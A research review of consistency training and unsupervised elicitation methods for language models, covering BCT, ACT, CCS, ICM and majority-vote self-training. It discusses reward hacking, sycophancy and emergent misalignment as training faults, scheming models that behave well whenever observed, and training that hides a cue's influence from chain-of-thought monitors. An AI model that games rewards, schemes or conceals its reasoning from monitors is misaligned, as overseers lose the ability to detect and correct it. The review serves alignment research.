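The table shows the average change in each fault for the smaller models. The last column covers all seven methods and also includes the 70-billion-parameter models.

| Fault | Rate before (%) | ACT (points) | BCT (points) | Other five methods (points) | Runs that improved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 76.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 | −27.7 to −1.5 | 63 |
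| Emergent misalignment | 18.0 | −17.2 | −17.5 | −5.3 to +0.2 | 72 |
| Spurious correlation | 40.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 | −3.9 to +2.5 | 50 |
| Sycophancy | 77.6 | +18.8 | +10.0 | −1.7 to +7.8 | 25 |

(The paper reports 602 runs, but its tables add up to 682. It seems to have counted 80 runs for ACT and BCT together when there were 80 of each. Its text also gives different figures for some of the other five methods, so the ones here come from its tables.)

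ACT reduced reward hacking in all 20 of its runs but reduced sycophancy in only 2 of 20. BCT reduced sycophancy in 7 of its 20 runs, which could easily be chance. Among the other methods, diverse decoding did best against reward hacking, but its effect varied greatly between models. It cut the rate by 61.3 points on Llama 3.1 8B, while no labelling method cut it by more than 0.7 points on GPT-OSS-20B.

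In 25% of the sycophancy runs, the fault became rarer. The other 75% include any runs in which nothing changed, and a model that already agrees with nearly every wrong answer has little room to get worse. The statistical tests also treat the 174 sycophancy runs as independent, although they started from only 27 organisms, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The figures for ACT and BCT have a more serious problem. Models trained with these methods scored 28.2% and 25.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other five methods scored about 52%. (These numbers are incompatible with another table, which groups scores by base model, so at least one of the two is wrong.) If the low scores are right, ACT and BCT destroyed most of the models' general ability. Such a model may be unable to exploit a grading scheme, and this would count as an improvement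 on the test.

The test of emergent misalignment left out incoherent answers, so it is less exposed to this problem. But its questions contained no cue, so training the model to copy its clean behaviour onto wrapped prompts should have changed its answers little. Yet the misalignment almost disappeared. The large falls are therefore doubtful evidence about consistency. Damage from training is a plausible cause, especially since earlier studies of BCT and ACT mostly found small losses of ability. According to the paper's appendix, its versions of these methods also seem to recompute the clean target from the changing model at each step, whereas Irpan and colleagues fixed the target in advance, which keeps the clean behaviour from drifting.

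As a side effect, the training also raised the average score on StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, from 0.003 to 0.113. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The main text describes this as more harmful compliance, which is what a higher score normally means, but one paragraph in the appendix describes higher scores as safer.

### How choosing among answers can amplify a fault

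Africa and Mani expected the effect to depend on how a method chooses among the model's answers. Several methods generate a few candidates, give each a score and keep the highest. Let η(s) be the share of answers with score s that are misaligned:

η(s) = P(misaligned | score = s)

Their proposition is that if η rises with the score, keeping the highest-scoring candidate makes misaligned answers at least as common as before, and adding candidates never reduces this effect. If η falls with the score, selection has the opposite effect.

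Suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. Of the high-scoring answers, 60% are misaligned, and of the low-scoring ones, 20%. The overall rate is 40%. Now the model writes two answers and keeps the better-scoring one. Both are low-scoring a quarter of the time, so the chosen answer is high-scoring 75% of the time, and the misalignment rate becomes:

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%

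With three candidates, 55% of selected answers are misaligned, and with many the rate approaches 60%, the rate among high-scoring answers. If instead 20% of high-scoring answers and 60% of low-scoring answers are misaligned, selecting from two candidates lowers the rate to 30%. If 40% of each group is misaligned, selection doesn't change the rate, however many candidates there are.

The result is useful because a developer can estimate η before training by sampling answers and checking whether the high-scoring ones are worse. But the result describes the answers that go into the training data, and the model's behaviour after training also depends on what it learns from them.

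### Why selection does not explain most of the results

The researchers sorted answers into ten groups by score to measure η and found that it was nearly flat. For most combinations of method and fault, the misalignment rate differed by less than 10 points between groups. For example, the rate of reward hacking in the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama ranged from 47% to 56%. Choosing answers only from the best or worst group would move the average in that case by about 5 points. Yet the labelling methods raised reward hacking in the two largest models by 23 points on average.

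They also varied the number of candidates, using Llama 3.1 8B with reward hacking. The organism's starting rate in this experiment was 22.8%, far below the 76.1% average in the main one. The table shows the reported changes in that rate:

| Method | 1 candidate | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | −17.1 | −12.2 | −19.5 | −17.0 | −9.8 |
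| Diverse decoding | −14.6 | +9.8 | +4.9 | −7.3 | −9.8 |
| Self-rewarding | −22.0 | −11.9 | −7.3 | 0.0 | −7.3 |

The fall is largest for two of the methods, and nearly the largest for the third, when there is only one candidate and so nothing to select. Adding candidates did not steadily increase the effect in either direction, which the proposition would require if selection were the cause.

The third test was a control called *greedy self-training*. The model writes one answer to each prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and then trains on those answers without scoring or filtering them. This reduced reward hacking in 70% of runs, by 7.1 points on average, and emergent misalignment in 80% of runs, by 0.8 points. These results match or exceed those of several of the consistency methods, though diverse decoding reduced reward hacking much more.

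The pattern was different for sycophancy. Greedy self-training changed it by −0.7 points on average, while four of the five labelling methods raised it by 4.2 to 7.8 points. Africa and Mani conclude that training on self-generated answers suppresses some faults and that selection or refinement strengthens sycophancy. The evidence for the second conclusion is weak, because in direct comparisons on the same models, only multi-view consistency was significantly worse than the control (p = 0.042, before correcting for multiple comparisons). Most of the labelling methods also sampled their answers more randomly than the control did, which could account for part of the difference.

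A related experiment used a separately trained reward model to choose the answers, as many developers do in ordinary training. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, but it rose by an average of just 1.5 points. So the pattern does not depend on the model judging itself, though it was very weak here.

Africa and Mani favor *distributional shift* as the explanation. The training answers as a whole differ from what the organism usually writes, so learning from them changes it even if nobody filtered out the bad answers. For example, if an organism hacks in 40% of ordinary samples, its most probable answer might still be honest, and greedy self-training would then reinforce honesty. They reached this explanation mainly by ruling out selection, and they say a full causal account is still missing.

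In another experiment, they replaced half of the training answers with another model's. Answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama doubled the reduction in reward hacking, while answers from the stronger 70-billion-parameter model nearly eliminated the reduction. This suggests that the source of the answers matters more than their quality. But a rate that starts at 22.8% can't fall by the reported 39 points, so the figures contain an error or use a different unit.

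### Brittle and coherent faults

The same training weakens reward hacking but strengthens sycophancy. Africa and Mani suggest that this is because reward hacking is *brittle*, taking many forms that vary with the task and the sample, while sycophancy is *coherent*, since agreeing with the user works the same way everywhere.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of its answers and gives the same good answer in the other 40%. If the misbehaviour consists of six different hacks at 10% each, the good answer is the most common one, and a method that favours the most common answer will reinforce it. If the 60% are all the same flattering reply, the method will reinforce that reply instead, and collecting more samples won't help. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this kind of error, where the model's most common answer is wrong,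 from chance errors in a small sample.

To test the idea, the researchers compared the training answers that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model gave to the same prompts. The KL divergence between the two models' answers was about ten times as large for reward hacking as for sycophancy. The sycophantic answers mostly followed one template of validation and praise, while the hacks varied widely.

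This fits the explanation, but the tasks also differed. The reward-hacking tasks ranged from programming to word games, while the sycophancy prompts all concerned greatest common divisors. Answers to varied tasks may well differ more even when they are all honest. A better test would compare a brittle and a coherent fault on the same task.

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) provide some independent support in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They studied a method in which a model answers each question 64 times and earns a reward for matching the majority. They added harmful requests to a set of maths questions and trained five small models on the mixture. They conclude that the training strengthens whichever behaviour was already dominant. One model's compliance with one set of harmful requests did rise from 82% to 94%. But a smaller model that had complied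 with 74% of the same kind of request complied with none after training, so dominance can't be the whole explanation.

Coherence explains that case better. The method compares only the end of each answer, and refusals tend to end in the same few words, while harmful answers end in many different ways. Refusals can therefore form the largest group of matching answers even when most answers are harmful. Khattar and colleagues give the same explanation for why harmful behaviour grew less than refusal did.

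It is less clear that emergent misalignment is brittle. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that the bad behaviour faded as test prompts became less similar to the harmful training data. Rewriting the same harmful content in a different format, for example as code instead of advice, cut the effect by 52.5% on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, seemed to reverse the misalignment with just 40 examples of good financial advice. However, the good answers were longer than the bad ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, by contrast, found that general misbehaviour is a "more stable and more efficient" solution for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to the subject of the training data. This finding and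 Li and Dai's may both be right, since a model could readily learn to misbehave in general and still do so less when prompts look unlike its training data.

With the largest models, the two 70-billion-parameter Llamas, all ten runs reduced emergent misalignment (by 22.2 points on average), but none reduced reward hacking. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models hack more coherently. That is possible, but they did not test it, and they had only two organisms for each fault. If they are right, whether a fault is brittle depends on the model.

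### Models that start out sound

Irpan and colleagues found that BCT and ACT reduce sycophancy, while Africa and Mani found that sycophancy rose. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before training. The Google models that Irpan and colleagues used mostly behaved well on clean prompts, so consistency training spread good behaviour. Africa and Mani's sycophantic model organisms agreed with 77.6% of wrong answers before training, and their own answers were often already sycophantic.

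This explanation works well for the labelling methods but less well for BCT and ACT. In the paper's example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds that the user thinks it is 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion, so the model's answer to it can't be sycophantic, and copying that answer should have helped. Loss of ability may be a better explanation here too. A model that can no longer work out the divisor has no basis for correcting the user. The judge in this test had to classify each reply as agreeing or correcting, so a confused reply could easily have counted as agreement.

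The labelling methods' effect on sycophancy depended heavily on the starting model. They raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no training as an assistant, and lowered it by 0.2 points on the instruction-tuned version. Africa and Mani conclude that instruction tuning protects a model against this effect, but add that it may not help developers who apply consistency training to a base model first.

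Across all five smaller models, the labelling methods raised sycophancy by an average of 4.1 points. If the two Llama models account for +19.8 and −0.2, the other three must average only about +0.3. Nearly all of the average increase therefore comes from one base model, which is little reason to expect a similar rise in a finished chatbot.

Gautam and Shah's inoculated models provide better evidence that the clean answers matter. These models behaved well unless the prompt described the fault, and BCT removed almost all of the remaining bad behaviour. As a control, the researchers trained the same models on 200 ordinary instructions and responses. This removed only part of the bad behaviour, so further training alone can't explain the full improvement. Unlike Africa and Mani's model organisms, these models already had good behaviour to copy.

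### Scheming

None of these experiments covers *scheming*, in which a model pursues its own goals while pretending to share those of its developers. Africa and Mani expect scheming to be a coherent fault, because a single goal would guide the model's behaviour across many situations. Under their explanation, consistency training would then preserve or strengthen scheming, as it did with sycophancy in the base Llama model.

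A scheming model has a reason to behave well whenever it might be observed. If it gives good answers to both the clean and the wrapped prompt, there is no disagreement to train on, and its goal stays the same. Training could make a difference only if the model behaved well on one version of some prompt and badly on the other. BCT might then remove the bad behaviour in that situation, provided the good version was the target, but the model could still have the goal that produced that behaviour. The 108 organisms provide little evidence about such a case, because they misbehaved openly and the researchers could measure each fault directly.

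## Can agreement alone teach a model what is true?

BCT and ACT train a model to match its own behaviour on clean prompts. Other methods have no such target and rely on agreement alone. They start with a large set of questions with no answers supplied and look for the answers that fit together best, in the hope that these are true. If this worked, developers could train models on questions that no person can answer.

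### A search for truth in the activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced *contrast-consistent search* (CCS). It leaves the language model unchanged and works on its activations:

1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
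3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the last word alone doesn't tell the two apart.
4. Train a *probe*, a small classifier that turns activations into a number between 0 and 1. This number stands for the probability that the statement is true.

The probe's loss on each question has two terms:

Loss = [ p(yes) − (1 − p(no)) ]² + min( p(yes), p(no) )²

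The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they must for a statement and its negation. A probe could make it zero by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No" has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25.

No step uses a correct answer. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features inside a language model other than truth obey these rules, so a probe with a low loss would probably have found truth. Such a probe might even work on a model that lies, though they did not test this.

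Across five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted to remove any general preference for one label). A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. CCS was also about half as sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80% on the same model.

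### Other features fit the loss equally well

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't single out truth. Their construction is short:

1. Choose any property that a question either has or lacks, such as an even number of letters.
2. If the question has the property, give its "Yes" version a probability of 1 and its "No" version 0.
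3. If it lacks the property, do the reverse.

The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, the best possible value. But this probe answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" (14 letters) and "Are cats birds?" (12 letters).

A second theorem covers probes with an imperfect loss. Take any probe and any other way of answering the questions. Wherever the two disagree, replace both of the probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The probe now gives the other set of answers, and its loss is the same as before. (This requires a slightly corrected loss that treats high and low probabilities alike.)

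These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training would find them. A simple probe can't count letters unless the activations already contain that information. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested which features the search finds in practice, using CCS and two standard methods that ignore the consistency rules: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

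In one experiment, Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, read film reviews, and the task was to classify each one as positive or negative. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on this task fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. A method meant to recover the truth despite misleading text had therefore picked up the misleading text instead. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect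 only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

CCS probes sometimes followed an opinion even when the prompt did not state it. In another test, example answers showed that Alice gets the topic of a text wrong whenever it is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer for these texts.

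The consistency rules may also have contributed little to the original success. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, PCA on the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations reached 70.1% accuracy, only 1.1 points below CCS, so most of the accuracy seems to come from using paired statements. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the word "Yes" or "No", and that CCS assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge.

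Burns and colleagues suggested adding more consistency rules. This would rule out letter counts, but probably not Alice's opinions. Someone who believes in astrology can also avoid affirming both a claim and its negation, and a model that predicts what such people write needs some representation of what they believe. Burns had argued in 2022 that only a few features would pass every test, so people could examine each one to find the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, because text on the internet reflects the beliefs of countless political groups, cultures and famous people, but nobody has counted how many such features there are.

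### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, took a different approach, called *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another, and then fine-tunes the model on them. The score of a labelled dataset D is:

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

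Here xᵢ is an example, such as a claimed solution to a maths problem, and yᵢ is its label, "True" or "False". P is the probability the model assigns to this label given the other examples and their labels. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. A contradiction is a pair of labels that breaks a simple rule, for example by marking two different answers to the same problem as true.

The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the model's most probable label, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls, it usually discards the change, and does so more often as the search goes on.

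Four claims from the paper show where the information comes from:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The rules require only that one claim in each pair be true, which leaves four possible labellings. Two of them apply a single principle throughout, either that lying and hacking are good or that honesty and correct code are. Both are logically consistent, so the model's choice between them depends on what it learned about the meaning of "harmless" from its pretraining text.

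The table shows how accurate Llama models were after training on labels from ICM or from people. The CCS column gives the accuracy of the best probe.

| Task | CCS (%) | ICM (%) | Labels from people or an answer key (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |
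| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | – | 79.7 | 80.5 |

(For the helpfulness task, the last column uses labels from single crowdworkers. The other labels in that column are the correct ones.)

On the last task, people were right only 60% of the time, so the method drew out an ability that human labellers could not have taught. Wen and colleagues were suspicious of such good results, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on another model. The model may have seen some of these public datasets in pretraining, but that can't explain all the results, because ICM also worked on private data. The researchers used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on the labels, and used that to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse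 on maths and code. But the scores came from another reward model, so they don't directly show how people would rate the two assistants.

In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues made a second set of labels with as many errors as ICM's, but with the errors placed at random. Models learned less from these labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's errors are also systematic, and a model trained on its labels would learn those errors as part of the concept.

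### Where the search for labels fails

ICM can find only concepts that the model already associates with the task. Wen and colleagues built a task in which a poem counted as better than another if it mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance, because nothing in the data or the model pointed to that preference.

It is also vulnerable to a solution that gives every example the same label. When the researchers removed the rule against contradictions, the search nearly always ended in that solution on the helpfulness task but rarely did on the misconceptions task.

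Wen and colleagues present mutual prediction as their answer to Farquhar and colleagues. It is a stronger requirement than the CCS loss, because labels based on letter counts would be hard to predict from one another, though it would not exclude labels based on political stance, which would be easy to predict. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested unsupervised methods on data that contained a prominent feature other than truth, and every method lost accuracy. On a set of political statements, most methods labelled by political stance even when the prompt specified factual correctness. Sycophancy seems to have interfered with them more than punctuation or grammatical tense did, probably because it is more prominent inside the model.

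### Rewarding the majority answer

Reinforcement learning offers a simpler way to use agreement. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model write 32 solutions to each maths problem. They gave a reward of 1 to every solution whose final answer matched the most common answer, and 0 to the rest. Training then made the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeated with new problems.

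Suppose a model gives only two answers to a problem. In one case it gives the right answer 60% of the time, and in the other 40%. The table shows how often the majority is right:

| Solutions in the vote | Right answer has 60% (%) | Right answer has 40% (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 65 | 35 |
| 33 | 88 | 12 |
| 101 | 98 | 2 |

With many solutions, the vote nearly always goes to the answer that was already more common, and training makes that answer more common still. Each model eventually gives only one answer, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The chance that two solutions agree rises from 52% to 100% for both models, so agreement can't show which model is right.

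This kind of training can still raise accuracy. If 75 of 100 problems are like the first case and 25 are like the second, accuracy rises from 55% to 75%, but the model never solves the second group, which it used to get right 40% of the time. Taking a majority vote among the untrained model's answers to each problem would also give 75%. In this simple picture, training makes the vote unnecessary but adds no new ability. A real model might do better, because practice on one problem can help with another.

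As with brittle faults, the right answer can still win with 40% of the vote if the wrong solutions are scattered.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, state the general result as a proposition. If only the majority answer earns a reward, the probability of the answer that was initially most likely converges to 1 as training proceeds, so training reinforces the error if that answer is wrong. The proposition doesn't account for random variation in which answers are sampled. When each vote uses 33 solutions, an answer that the model gives 40% of the time still wins 12% of the votes held, and a few early wins could change the outcome when two answers are close.

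### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three problem sets without the correct answers, then tested it on separate competition problems. For every set, peak accuracy was about twice that of the untrained model. For two of the sets, this matched training with the correct answers. Trained on the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, the model reached about 75% of the final accuracy achieved by training with the correct answers.

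Accuracy on DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. At the same time, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting point. Its solutions had become essentially random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem. Training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

Zhang and colleagues use their proposition to explain such collapses, but it accounts for only part of what happened. If training only made the model settle on its most common answer to each problem, accuracy would level off near that of the original majority vote, as in the example with 100 problems, and would not fall below where it started. A collapse also requires a change that spreads from one problem to all the others. Zhang and colleagues mention one such change, in which the model answers "0" to every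 maths problem and so always agrees with itself and earns the full reward.

An experiment with a small dataset supports this distinction. When Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on the 30 problems of a 2024 competition, it came to give the same answer each time it attempted a given problem, for nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They suspect that with so few problems, the votes soon become unanimous and training has nothing left to change. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the solutions disagree, and giving the same answer to every problem is an easy way to remove the disagreement.

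### How to prevent the collapse

Early stopping is the simplest remedy. Shafayat and colleagues held back 1% of the DAPO problems, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests was also close to its best at that point. This method needs some correct answers, though fewer than 200.

Another remedy is to take the votes before training begins and keep the results as fixed labels. A constant answer then no longer earns the full reward, because the labels don't change with the model. Training on fixed labels was stable and reached about the same accuracy as training with fresh votes. Irpan and colleagues took the same precaution by recording a model's clean behaviour in advance. However, any wrong majorities remain in the labels.

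A third option is to train on easier problems. The researchers kept the one-third of DAPO problems with the largest majorities, which they could select without knowing the correct answers. The model trained on these problems for three passes without collapsing, and did about as well as a model trained with correct answers on all of DAPO. Large majorities are more likely to be right, so this filter removes many of the cases in which a vote would reinforce an error, but it can't remove errors that the model makes consistently. All of these results come from one model and one subject.

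Zhang and colleagues changed the reward itself. Their method, CoVo, splits each solution into steps and checks which final answer the model gives the highest probability at each step. It rewards solutions whose steps favor their own final answer early and consistently. On general-knowledge questions, an average of 82% of the steps in correct solutions favored the solution's own answer, compared with 24% in incorrect ones. The reward also stayed accurate for longer than a majority vote did.

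With a small Qwen model, CoVo's final accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems was 68.2%, compared with 67.8% for majority voting, a difference of only two problems. CoVo doesn't stop a model from giving every problem the same answer either, since a solution that heads for "0" from its first step is perfectly consistent.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues met the same problem in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), without changing a model's weights. They had a small Llama model answer 100 maths problems repeatedly, and each prompt included some of its latest answers to the other problems. In preliminary runs the answers sometimes collapsed. They reduced this by generating half of the new answers without any earlier answers in the prompt, which kept the model closer to its starting point.

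Even so, accuracy in their best setting rose from 24.9% to a peak of 45.9%, then fell to 35.6% by the last of the 40 rounds. The peak is the average of each run's best round. Identifying that round requires the correct answers, so early stopping would probably achieve somewhat less in practice. On problems the model had not worked on, accuracy rose from about 30% to 40%.

Developers could also reward agreement across rephrased versions of a question. This should help with errors that depend on the wording, such as answering 12 to one version of a problem and 15 to another. It would not help when a model makes the same error in every version, and a model that gave the same answer to every question would pass this test too.

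The most direct remedy is to obtain correct answers to some of the questions. Shafayat and colleagues leave training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled problems to future work, but a developer can already use a few labels as a check. With 100 labels, they can estimate the accuracy of the majority answer to within about 10 percentage points and use that to decide whether to train at all.

Labels for easy cases may not be enough. *Three Concrete Challenges* also tested methods that learn from easy labelled examples and apply what they learned to harder ones. These methods, too, mostly followed the most prominent feature. To teach the difference between truth and political stance, the labelled examples have to include both true and false statements from each side.

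### When agreement tracks truth

Training on a majority vote raises accuracy if the right answer is the model's most common answer on enough of the questions, and if the model can't earn the reward by ignoring the questions. For methods such as ICM, the model must assign a higher probability to the full set of true labels than to any other set that obeys the consistency rules.

Qiu and colleagues make the second condition precise. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set, when it predicts each answer from the ones before it. ICM maximises a close relative of this quantity. Let B be the number of bits needed to write down all the true answers using the model's predictions, so that B is small when the model finds the truth easy to predict. Suppose a developer has N correct labels and chooses the answers that best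 combine accuracy on those labels with coherence. Then, in slightly simplified notation, with probability 1 − δ:

accuracy ≥ 1 − √( (4B + 2.9 + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N )

With 10,000 labels and δ = 5%, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if the true answers take 100 bits to encode, but 37% if they take 1,000. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the model already predicts the truth, which is why Qiu and colleagues recommend starting from a pretrained model. This is a worst-case bound, so actual accuracy may be much higher.

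The formula also contains N, and it guarantees nothing without labels. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining already supplies the missing supervision, because a model's predictions reflect all the text it was trained on. They support this with an informal argument.

Another of their experiments suggests which falsehoods agreement can expose. They asked GPT-5 for honest solutions to hard maths problems and for wrong but convincing ones. A very small model, far too weak to check the mathematics, assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it read them one at a time. But when it read several solutions to related problems together, the honest ones helped it predict one another more than the deceptive ones did. Unrelated lies about different problems tend not to fit together. Solutions that all applied the same mistaken theory would fit together much better, but GPT-5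 was not asked to write solutions of that kind.

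## Does the training hide a cue's influence instead of removing it?

Since agreement between answers can't show whether a model is right, developers also read the model's reasoning. If it contains a sentence such as "The user thinks it's (B), and they may know better", the reader knows to distrust the answer. Some developers use a second model, a *monitor*, to look for such sentences. Consistency training could remove them without fully removing the cue's influence on the answer.

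### Why copying a clean response removes the mention

A clean prompt contains no cue, so the model's response to it can't mention one. BCT trains the model to give that same response to the wrapped prompt. This teaches the model both to answer as it would have without the cue and to not mention the cue.

Suppose a model would respond to the wrapped helium question with "The user suggests (B), but (D) is correct." That response is correct and discloses the cue. BCT still makes it less likely, because the recorded response doesn't mention a user's suggestion.

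If a cue doesn't affect the model's answer, the model has no influence to report, and leaving the cue out of its reasoning does no harm. But training can teach the model both to ignore cues and to stop mentioning them, and the second lesson may generalise further than the first. A new kind of cue might then sway the model without being mentioned. Researchers call this *obfuscation*, though the model need not be trying to hide anything.

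OPCT should have the same side effect. Its teacher is given only the clean prompt, so it assigns a very low probability to a phrase like "the user suggests", and training makes the student less likely to write it. ACT's loss doesn't use a written response, but it also pushes the model towards the state it would be in if there were no cue to mention. The direct evidence so far is about BCT.

When Chua and colleagues introduced BCT, they found that GPT-3.5 rarely mentioned a cue's influence even before training, so BCT could not make such mentions much rarer. They read 1,040 responses in which a model had given the answer the cue pointed to. When the cue was a user's suggestion, GPT-3.5 mentioned its influence 4% of the time before training and never after BCT. When the cue was an argument for a wrong option, it did so 4% of the time before and 6% after. They found no mentions of the other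 cues' influence.

Models that reason at length before answering mention a cue's influence more often than other models do. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a study by Chua and Evans (2025) in which they did so in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for other models, when given artificial cues such as a Stanford professor's opinion. The gap may not extend to biases that come from the model itself. *Biases in the Blind Spot* compared a reasoning model with a standard one and found that both had unmentioned biases about applicants' ethnicity, and that the reasoning model also had one about gender.

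### Less influence can mean more hidden influence

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, give a formula that separates the two effects:

hidden influence = following rate × (1 − verbalisation rate)

The following rate is how often the model's answer agrees with the cue. The *verbalisation* rate is how often the reasoning behind those answers acknowledges the cue. (Gema and colleagues require it to state the decision to act on the cue, which is stricter than a mention.) Here is an example with made-up numbers:

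| Situation | Follows the cue (%) | Mentions it when following (%) | Hidden influence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 75 | 10 |
| After training, equally open | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| After training, less open | 20 | 25 | 15 |

Training has halved the cue's influence in both of the last two rows, but in the last row the hidden part has grown by half, from 10 cases to 15. A monitor that caught 30 out of 40 cases before training now catches 5 out of 20.

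How often a model follows a cue is a poor guide to how open it is about the cue's influence. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, planted wrong answers in the text around science questions and tested eleven models. Gemini 3 Flash followed the planted answers most often but was about average at concealing their influence. GPT-5.5 concealed their influence most, although it followed them only moderately often.

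They also tested OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of training. After supervised fine-tuning, it followed planted answers most often but was also most open about doing so. It often worked out the right answer, wrote that this conflicted with the planted one, and described giving in. The next stage, preference training with DPO, made the model follow planted answers less often but conceal their influence more. When it did follow one, it tended to build an argument that ended at the planted answer and present it as its own. Reinforcement learning then reduced following further without restoring the openness. None of these stages was consistency training, so BCT is probably not the only kind of training that can make a model both less suggestible and less open, though this evidence comes from one model family.

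How often a model acknowledges a cue also depends on where the cue comes from. Gema and colleagues gave 15 open models hints about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. Every model acknowledged the same text less often when it came from the tool, by between 8 and 77 percentage points. A developer who tests only with cues in the user's message could therefore overestimate how much a monitor will catch.

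### Testing whether BCT causes the loss

Imran, Gupta and colleagues tested this in the June 2026 paper that introduced RMCT. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, on a single kind of cue, in which the user gives an argument for a wrong option, says it is someone else's, and asks the model not to be biased by it. The training questions came from two fairly easy collections. The test used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions on expert subjects.

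The test used six of the nine kinds of cue from the original BCT experiments, and every cue pointed to a wrong option. Five of the six, including a user's suggested answer, were absent from training.

The researchers used two measures. The *towards-bias switch rate* is the share of questions on which adding the cue makes the model switch its answer to the cued option. The *bias verbalisation rate* is the share of responses containing any text that would make no sense without the cue.

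They calculated the second measure only for questions on which the model switched its answer to the cued option. If they had used all responses, a model that learned to ignore cues might have scored lower only because it had less reason to mention them. When the answer switches, the cue has apparently influenced it, so a failure to mention the cue is more worrying.

BCT reduced switching for the trained cue on both models. On Llama, it also reduced average switching across the five untrained cues. On GPT-OSS-20B, the average change for those cues was not statistically significant, mainly because BCT increased switching for one of them, the planted earlier reply. In this cue, the model appears to have already given a wrong answer, and the user asks it to explain its reasoning. It was the only cue with more than one turn of conversation.

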